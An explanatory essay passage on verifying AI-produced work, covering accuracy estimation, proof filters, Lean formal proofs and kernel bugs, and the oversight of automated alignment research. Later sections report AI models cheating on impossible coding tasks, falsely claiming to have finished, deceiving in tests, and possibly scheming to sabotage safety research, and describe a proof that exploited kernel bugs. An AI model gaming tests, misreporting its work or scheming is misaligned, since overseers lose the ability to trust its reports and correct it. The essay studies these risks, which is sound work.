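With four options and 60 matches in 1,000 questions, m is 0.06 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.06, or 82%. The AI made about 180 errors, and in a third of them the specialists happened to rule out the option it had chosen.

The estimate is less precise than one from a full answer key, because multiplying the match rate by three also multiplies its random error. Its standard error is

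3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

With 1,000 correct answers to compare against, the standard error would be √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points. Matching that precision would take about 3,440 ruled-out options. But one specialist in four would have said yes, so collecting 1,000 noes would also produce about 333 correct answers. Yin and colleagues give formulas for combining the two kinds of label, which would reduce the standard error here to about 1.5 points.

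The derivation requires the ruled-out option to be a random choice among the wrong ones. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, provided each specialist always gives a correct answer. If specialists could choose what to rule out, they would probably pick obviously wrong options, which the AI also avoids. If that halved the matches to 30, the formula would give 91% for an AI that was actually 82% accurate.

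Mistakes by the specialists, by contrast, lower the estimate. Suppose they rule out the correct answer in 20 of the 1,000 cases. The AI will have given that answer in about 16 of them, and each of these counts as a match. The estimate falls from 82% to about 77%. Overlapping fields would also cause problems. If Still's disease inflamed a patient's heart lining, a cardiologist and a rheumatologist might both say yes, or each might leave it to the other.

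Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists, so their experiments test the mathematics but not whether specialists can give reliable answers. On medical exam questions, the average estimate of GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 300 such labels was 92.7%, the same as with the full answer key. With ten options per question instead of four or five, the estimate varied by about 12 points between runs.

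Even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy is little help in judging the answer for one patient. In the example above, the labels identify 60 of the 180 wrong answers and miss the other 120, so as a check on individual answers they have a false acceptance rate of 67%.

### Looking for errors and confirming them

Mathematicians who use AI to work on open problems can receive far more proposed proofs than they have time to read, most of them wrong. An AI filter could discard the wrong ones, but it might also discard a rare correct proof and lose a discovery. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit how many correct proofs a filter may reject, and try to remove as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

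OSVerify, a method for checking proofs, separates finding possible errors from confirming them. A model first reads the whole proof and lists possible mistakes. It then splits the proof in two, splits the parts again, and looks for mistakes in each piece. A validator, which also sees the full proof, examines every suspected mistake 16 times and decides each time whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the proof invalid. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator judges any one mistake serious in a large enough share of its 16 checks.

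False alarms in the first step are tolerable because the second step removes many of them. Nie and colleagues reasoned that confirming a particular error is easier than searching a whole proof for one. They compared OSVerify with a simpler method that had the same model judge each proof 16 times and combined the verdicts by vote. Both methods were allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method accepted when run with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

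| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| Research-level problems (FirstProof-Eval) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

On average, OSVerify left people with 46% fewer wrong proofs to read than voting did, and the trained validator raised the reduction to 57%. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 proposed research-level proofs are correct, and each filter keeps 19 of those 20. A mathematician would have to read about 34 proofs for every correct one with voting, and about 23 with the untrained version of OSVerify.

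These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they scored. They also counted proofs rather than hours, and the wrong proofs that survive may take longer than average to read, since an AI searching piece by piece either missed their errors or didn't rate them as serious. The tests covered only mathematics, where people usually agree on whether an error invalidates a proof. It would be much harder to agree on whether an error invalidates a treatment plan.

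Nie and colleagues also tried OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found errors in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main results still held once the errors were corrected. Confirming the errors was much less work for the experts than checking a paper unaided, because they could start from a specific claim about a specific step. But a list of confirmed errors doesn't show that the rest of a paper is correct.

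### When the AI is much stronger than its checker

All these methods become harder to use as the difference in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a more capable opponent. In one game the overseer looks for a malicious flaw hidden in code, and in another it judges a debate. Overseers succeeded less often as the gap widened, but the rate of decline depended on the game. They did better in debate than in the other games, where they usually lost to much stronger opponents.

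Engels and colleagues describe ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is favored ten to one. They also consider a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises one stronger still. Smaller gaps in ability make each link more reliable, but the whole chain fails if any link fails.

Suppose an overseer succeeds 95% of the time against an opponent of equal ability, or odds of 19 to 1. If every 400 points of difference divides those odds by ten, the overseer would succeed about 66% of the time against an opponent 400 points stronger. If the gap were split into two steps of 200 points, each would succeed about 86% of the time, and both would succeed about 73% of the time. Four steps of 100 points would do worse than two, at about 70%, because more steps can fail.

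The calculation treats failures at different links as independent, which is optimistic if the models share blind spots. The games also had clear winners and used AI overseers, so they don't give a success rate for people. A person 400 points behind the AI at finding flaws in code might be much closer to it at noticing that a patient's travel history is missing.

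## When a computer has checked a proof, what is left for people to check?

The methods in the previous section work less well as an AI gets further ahead of its checker. Formal proof doesn't have this weakness, because a fairly simple program can confirm every step of a proof in a formal language, however much more capable the author is than the program or the people running it. People still have to make sure that the program checked the right thing.

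### How Lean works

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in other programming languages. A proof is an object of that type. Suppose h is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A. Lean treats h as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so h applied to a proves B. To check this step, Lean confirms that h takes something of type A and that a has that type. If a were instead a proof of another statement, C, Lean would reject the step.

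Hardly anyone writes out all these steps. People and AI models write short commands, which one part of Lean expands into a complete proof. That part is large and may contain mistakes, but a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the complete proof. A kernel without bugs accepts no wrong proofs, unlike AI tools that screen informal proofs, which accept some. The author's reputation and a confident tone don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof.

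A Lean file can compile without errors even if it contains a statement with no proof. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who think they have proved something, gives the example of 2 + 2 = 5, which anyone can define and name in Lean but nobody can prove. An author could also give the name TheRiemannHypothesis to a statement about something else, and then prove that. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, warns that Lean can't check whether a proved statement is the one its author intended.

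### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the model spent an average of three hours on each result. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Only three of the roughly 400 papers without code have been withdrawn, but hardly anyone can have read most of them closely yet.

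In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. The 45% figure counts papers instead, about 325 of them. Related papers can share a theorem, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that the 719 remaining papers fall into 372 families. It also quotes OpenAI's figure that about 42% of the main results have Lean code. If Buzzard's 290 theorems are that 42%, the release contains about 690 main results, slightly fewer than the number of papers.

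For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formal versions. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume Lean had checked the conjecture.

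Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? In mid-November, nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the OpenAI papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect the papers to fail.

### Does the code state the right theorem?

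Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it will, and anyone who tries to prove it will eventually find the mistake.

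A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally covered only exponents divisible by four, the statement would be true and a proof would compile, but Fermat's own seventeenth-century argument would be enough to prove it. Lean's conventions can also hide such mistakes. Eigner and colleagues mention that Lean assigns the value 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set, although in ordinary mathematics an empty set has no greatest lower bound. A theorem that the smallest number with some property is below 100 could then be true in Lean even if no number had the property.

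People can test a formal statement by changing one condition and running the proof again. In a correct version of Fermat's Last Theorem, replacing n ≥ 3 with n ≥ 2 should break the proof, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the proof still compiles, the statement doesn't mean what it seems to.

A Lean expert can read a two-line statement quickly, but for some theorems the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem says. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups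 carefully.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a good argument that no definition describes the wrong group, because if one did, the right group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so nobody could prove it. But a definition loose enough to match every group would make the theorem trivially true. Someone with limited time to read the 5,600 lines should therefore look mainly for definitions that match too many groups.

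The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, have already checked its formal statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of either can use the library's statement, so nobody has to trust the author's version.

### Does the code prove that theorem?

When Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the code. AI-written code could in principle delete a user's files, so Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, but the computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claim about the proof without seeing it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

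Most mathematicians can't borrow such a machine, so they have to trust the few people who have run the code. This problem is growing as projects get larger. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that the current way of running independent checkers won't work for projects of that size.

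Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author can add a false axiom or fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept the missing step. A Lean command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which should include at most three standard ones. A redefinition is harder to spot. According to the Lean community's guidelines, an author can change what "natural number" or "+" means in a file and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A tool called comparator guards against this by comparing the proved theorem with a separate, trusted copy of the statement.

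Lean's manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be "malicious", including all AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. This is a precaution, and the Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on a standard axiom that the site had said they didn't use. The most common problem was in the English text, where thirteen sentences claimed more than the files proved. AI agents read the text, so they may have missed others. The site is a small and unusual sample, but one would expect this pattern when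 a program checks the proofs and nothing comparable checks the sentences about them.

### Can the checker be wrong?

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the proof checker Lean accepted. It was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs.

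De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to a missing type check. Lean's kernel has to confirm that every argument in a proof has the right type, but in certain nested definitions it failed to check arguments that the rest of the definition never used. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan exploited this to write a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same method could have "proved" any statement, true or false. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

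Lean users guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker. The main one is nanoda, and Kumar's proof had passed it too. The version Kumar used had a different bug from the official kernel's, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because lean4lean's author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

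Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares using such a checker to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, because nanoda would have stopped proofs that exploited those mistakes, although a deliberate search was what found them.

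Since October, Lean has included four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the official kernel could undermine it, but only if the proof relied on the bug. Faults in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

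All these checkers assume that Lean's logic is consistent. It is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with an added axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are enormous sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Set theorists have worked with such axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, so a misstated theorem is a far more realistic worry.

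### Is the written proof the one that Lean checked?

Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim an author states in a paper, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool reports. Lean's verdict is reliable about the artefact, but it does not show that the artefact matches the claim. When an AI has translated one into the other, somebody has to compare them.

A computer-checked proof can match a published proof in two ways. It is statement-faithful if it proves the same theorem, with the same conditions and conclusion. It is argument-faithful if it also follows the published reasoning. Statement-faithfulness is enough to show that the theorem is true, but showing that the published proof is right requires both.

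The difference matters for OpenAI's best-known proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous open problem asked whether a smooth flow could "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, in a long paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean proof and finds that they differ in places. Lean has verified the theorem, so the dispute is only about the paper's argument.

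They begin with a much simpler example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a version in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had checked a proof of the theorem, but the proof they had given the model was still wrong.

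This happens because the model drafts a Lean proof and revises it until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can get a proof accepted only by using a different one.

One difference between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof is in a lemma about functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma bounds the size of the first m derivatives of an equation's solution, using derivatives of the equation's source term. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives and the Lean code uses m + 5.

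Both versions split the source into waves of frequency k. If the source's first m + 4 derivatives are bounded, the waves' amplitudes shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation multiplies this bound by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With m + 5 bounded derivatives, the terms shrink faster, so both bounds hold. The one in Lean is weaker because it requires one more bounded derivative of the source.

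The second difference is more substantial. At one point in the argument that two solutions must coincide, the paper bounds a pressure term using a single measure of the velocity. The Lean proof takes a different route and also requires a measure of how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

They argue only that Lean hasn't ruled out an error in the written proof, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. This matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse one of its lemmas, because the theorem can be true even if some of the lemmas are false. Anyone who used the lemma about the torus would be relying on a bound that the corresponding Lean code doesn't establish.

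Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. So no translator can be right about every possible text. But this theorem is about the worst case, and it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing a particular lemma with its Lean version. GPT-6 Astra identified both differences in a little over three minutes each. The model had been prompted to look for mistranslations, which makes false alarms more likely, but the researchers then checked the paper and the code themselves.

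*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven mathematicians who work on formal proof, is the closest thing to a reply. They have little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is correct, but they base this on the Lean version because they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. They also report that many of the paired papers and Lean files in the October release differ in subtle or significant ways. The two groups therefore agree on the main facts, but Bastounis and colleagues want reviewers to check the written argument, while Avigad and colleagues are more concerned that hardly anyone can follow it.

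Eigner and colleagues add that agreement between AI systems is no evidence that a translation is faithful, because the systems may share a misreading. This is slightly overstated, because two equivalent translations produced separately would be at least weak evidence.

Human reviewers can also check the wrong thing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, looked at 18 assessments of ten proofs that OpenAI published in August. In one case, PDF text-extraction software dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success, and an assessment objected to the resulting formula. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it once they saw the original. No confirmed error in a main result remained, although one reviewer found parts of another proof too compressed to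 verify.

Even a theorem that matches its Lean version exactly may not answer the question people cared about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is about a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't settle which version of a problem deserves the prize.

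### What is an answer worth without understanding?

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that AI is building up technical debt in mathematics. Programmers use this term for a shortcut that saves work now but causes more later. Cohn thinks the main value of a solution is the understanding it brings, because people who lack understanding can't work out what to ask next. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it fully.

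Cohn finds that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Somebody has to work through them, and the profession gives less credit for that than for the original discovery. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism and promised to improve the exposition of future papers in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the October release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

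The software engineer Adam Langley takes nearly the opposite view of proofs about programs. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) argues that if the statement is right and a proof of it exists, the proof's contents hardly matter. Langley makes exceptions for proofs that engineers may have to repair when the code changes and for proofs so complicated that they could use up the checker's memory. Otherwise, a proof that a program can never write outside its own memory protects the program's users from that kind of attack, whether or not anyone reads the proof.

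A verified answer can be useful immediately in mathematics too. Once someone finds a counterexample to a conjecture, everyone trying to prove it can stop. The value of a verified answer depends on how uncertain the answer was beforehand. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so Avigad and colleagues think Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of it probably has little lasting value, whereas the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes settled an open question.

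But later work usually needs more than the answer. One of OpenAI's August results was a group, a kind of algebraic structure, without a property called soficity. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how other mathematicians were soon able to build new examples on it because they had studied how the construction worked. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a sphere-packing result that a human team was already working on, and the team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again. Both cases support Cohn's view, at least for mathematics that other mathematicians hope to build on.

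It is also unclear whether someone who accepts a Lean proof knows that the theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts post, believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman is in much the same position as Hardwig's patient, who believes the cardiologist without knowing the medical evidence. The kernel is a better authority than most, though, because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, and other people have written programs whose results could contradict the kernel's.

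### Which other fields allow this kind of check?

Software comes closest, because a program is already a formal object and people can state exactly what it must do. Proofs that a program is correct used to be rare because they took so much work. Langley cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose team spent about ten times as long proving the code correct as designing and writing it. The proofs had more than 20 times as many lines as the code. AI models that write proofs could remove much of that work.

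Proof checkers can't make sure that people have stated every requirement. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break a compression library that came with Lean proofs. Claude ran more than 105 million tests in about 19 hours, feeding the library damaged or malicious files. It found four files that crashed the program and one memory flaw, but no error in anything the proofs covered. One weakness, in a part for which nobody had written a specification, let a malicious file stop the program. The memory flaw was in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that Lean programs need in order to run.

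Eigner and colleagues compare what different kinds of tools can establish.

| Tool | What a passing result shows | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the author's statement |
| Computer algebra | An identity holds under the stated assumptions | Whether the tool proved the general case or only tried examples |
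| Numerical software | The numbers are right to within a stated tolerance | Results close to that tolerance |
| Statistical software | The estimates follow from the data and model supplied | Whether the paper describes the same data and model |
| Physical simulation | The solution fits a simplified version of the model | Whether the model and its settings are the ones described |

In the last two rows, the claim is usually about the world, so even if the program matches the paper perfectly, someone still has to measure something to find out whether the data are accurate or the model is realistic. Similarly, a programmer could prove that software for calculating steroid doses never exceeds the safe limit for whatever weight a nurse enters, but no proof can show that the nurse weighed the right patient or that the patient has Still's disease.

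## What follows for the oversight of advanced AI?

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. People still decide whether each new system is safe to use, but they increasingly rely on work they haven't read closely.

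Oversight could fail in four steps. First, people approve work they can't assess. Second, developers train models to produce work that people approve. Third, the errors that remain are mostly ones reviewers can't see. Finally, someone relies on that work for a decision where a mistake would do serious harm, such as whether to release a powerful new system.

There is good evidence that people approve work they can't assess. Laypeople and doctors did so in experiments, and programmers may be starting to do the same. Bodkin and colleagues studied code reviews at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Very roughly, reviewers wrote about 30% more comments in total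 (0.46 × 2.83 ≈ 1.3), so comments per line probably fell because reviewers had far more to read, rather than because they became lazier. Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers understand less, but some researchers admit that they do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Outsiders often couldn't check the work even if they had the time. Ding and colleagues found that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 automated research systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

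Developers routinely train models on human approval, although automatic tests supply much of the reward for tasks such as coding. It is partly true by definition that errors gather where reviewers are weakest, because any error left after review is one the reviewer missed. Whether training also makes errors harder to see is less certain, because the 2024 experiment that measured this used a model that often couldn't see the text it was answering questions about. Models do produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures include only the cases the testers detected.

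Developers already use AI-produced evidence to judge whether a model is safe. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude does most of the reading of test transcripts, and that audits run by AI agents are the best available measure of whether a model behaves as intended. Nobody has shown that a false assessment of this kind has caused a disaster, so that outcome is still conjecture.

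### How honest research could give a false result

Bowkis and colleagues develop this worry for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One popular plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. Each generation of agents would help people study the next one and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate were low enough, the new agents would join the research and help assess their successors.

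Agents that were already scheming could sabotage this research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. The agents and the reviewers might all miss an error in an individual study. People might also combine sound studies and become far too confident in the overall conclusion.

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and agents run ten studies to find out. A harmless model passes every study, and a scheming one passes each with probability 50%. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, the odds that it is scheming fall from 1:4 to

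(1/4) × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096,

or a probability of about 0.02%. Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass everything. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 10.1%. The odds are about 1:40 and the probability is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. Another thousand studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

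Human researchers make both kinds of error too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to catch. One is the pressure to win approval, which favours mistakes that look right to reviewers. Another is that agents make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might never check the file names. Models can also recognise authorship from slight clues, so the model under study might detect a test written by an AI even if the file name is harmless.

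AI agents' results are likely to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because copies of one model share their training and their blind spots. The volume of research makes these correlations harder to trace and leaves reviewers less time for each study. A solution for systems far more capable than people might also depend on concepts that people can't follow, in which case they couldn't find an error in it.

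Some of these reasons have more support than others. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and the growth in volume is obvious. Unfamiliar mistakes could be harder to catch, but a strange error sometimes stands out. Arguments that nobody can follow are mostly a problem for the future. The closest example so far is OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof, which several mathematicians found largely incomprehensible. They could fall back on a version in the proof checker Lean, but no proof checker can confirm that a model isn't scheming.

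In most fields, trial and error eventually corrects bad judgement. It works well in physics, where experiments are decisive, and less well in psychology, where many published findings have failed to replicate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it works even less well in alignment, because a mistaken safety assessment may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released. In the meantime, flawed measurements could spread. If an agent invents a poor measure of honesty and other agents spend months improving models' scores on it, all of their work will be flawed too.

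This argument applies only to failures that stay hidden until it is too late. Developers have corrected many visible ones. Leike reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception in Anthropic's tests, and that the company fixed most of the problem before release.

### Can people keep up one step at a time?

Leike's main reply is that people don't have to assess a superintelligence directly. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They should be able to understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. That model can then help with a slightly more capable one. Leike expects the change to be gradual enough for developers to adapt their safeguards.

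As in a chain of AI overseers, small steps make each assessment easier, but a single failure can undermine every later one. Readable work also offers no protection if there is too much of it for people to read. A reader commented under Leike's post that doubtful judgements aren't presented separately for someone to inspect. An agent makes dozens of them within a single programming task, such as deciding what to plot and which odd result to mention.

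The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the plan in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that if people could have solved the alignment problem unaided, they must be able to recognise good alignment research. They may still fail to recognise it when an AI produces it, he says, because people judge research partly by who did it and how. A reader usually has good grounds to believe that a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer, but may have no such grounds for a model. To replace that evidence, researchers would have to study how models behave across many situations and what happens inside them.

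Carlsmith also distinguishes research that people evaluate by experiment from research that they evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing. People have a good record with experimental science and a much weaker one with questions like those in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where disagreements last for decades. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment work, which could test ways of checking the other kind.

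Bowkis and colleagues would answer that someone still has to judge what all the experiments show together. Carlsmith agrees that this is at least partly a conceptual task, but doubts that assessing a model at the level of top human experts would require much new conceptual work from AI. They differ mostly over how much of that judgement people can make themselves. Nobody has tried to make it for a model at that level, so the question is open.

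### Learning from tasks that people can check

Another hope is that models trained on tasks with clear answers will also do well on tasks without them. Researchers can measure one version of this, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of questions, and the strong model would score 90% if it learned from the correct answers. If it learns from the supervisor's flawed labels and scores 81%, it has closed

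(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70%

of the gap. Leike lists this measure, called performance gap recovered, among the ways to make progress in alignment research measurable.

The calculation needs the correct answers, though, and nobody has them for the tasks that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues imagine training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. A good theory of when skills carry over or a reliable way to check a few of the hard cases would help, but neither exists yet. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year.

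Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which helps with any part of the research that has an exact test. Dividing a large question into smaller ones can make more of it checkable. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But methods such as debate don't yet have a good way to combine uncertain, correlated answers, and the ten studies above went wrong at that step.

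### What existing institutions can offer

Societies already rely on experts whose work their managers can't judge. A hospital director, for example, doesn't check the surgeon's technique. Bodkin and colleagues mention several such arrangements: US regulators examine and license the people who operate nuclear reactors, EU law requires a qualified person to answer for the quality of medicines, and US law makes executives certify their company's accounts.

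These arrangements suggest that an overseer doesn't need to know everything the expert knows. But they work under conditions that advanced AI may not meet. Engineers understand the principles of a reactor, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its code. Human experts are also separate people, so a second surgeon can notice what the first one missed. And institutions have learned a great deal from accidents, which is acceptable only when the accidents are small enough to survive. US bank regulators, who have long supervised banks' mathematical models, left generative AI out of their revised guidance in 2026 because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

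### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose borrowing another tool from these older institutions, the oral examination. In a comprehension audit, outside experts choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and test whether the people responsible for it understand it. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, however much of it an AI did.

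The auditors first read the code, the design documents and the records of decisions. They then call the team to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, with too little notice to cram. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No single person has to know everything, but every important aspect needs at least one person who knows it. The standard is strictest for the design, the code and the research process, and somewhat lower for the findings. Nobody has to explain a model's behaviour in more depth than the field as a whole understands it.

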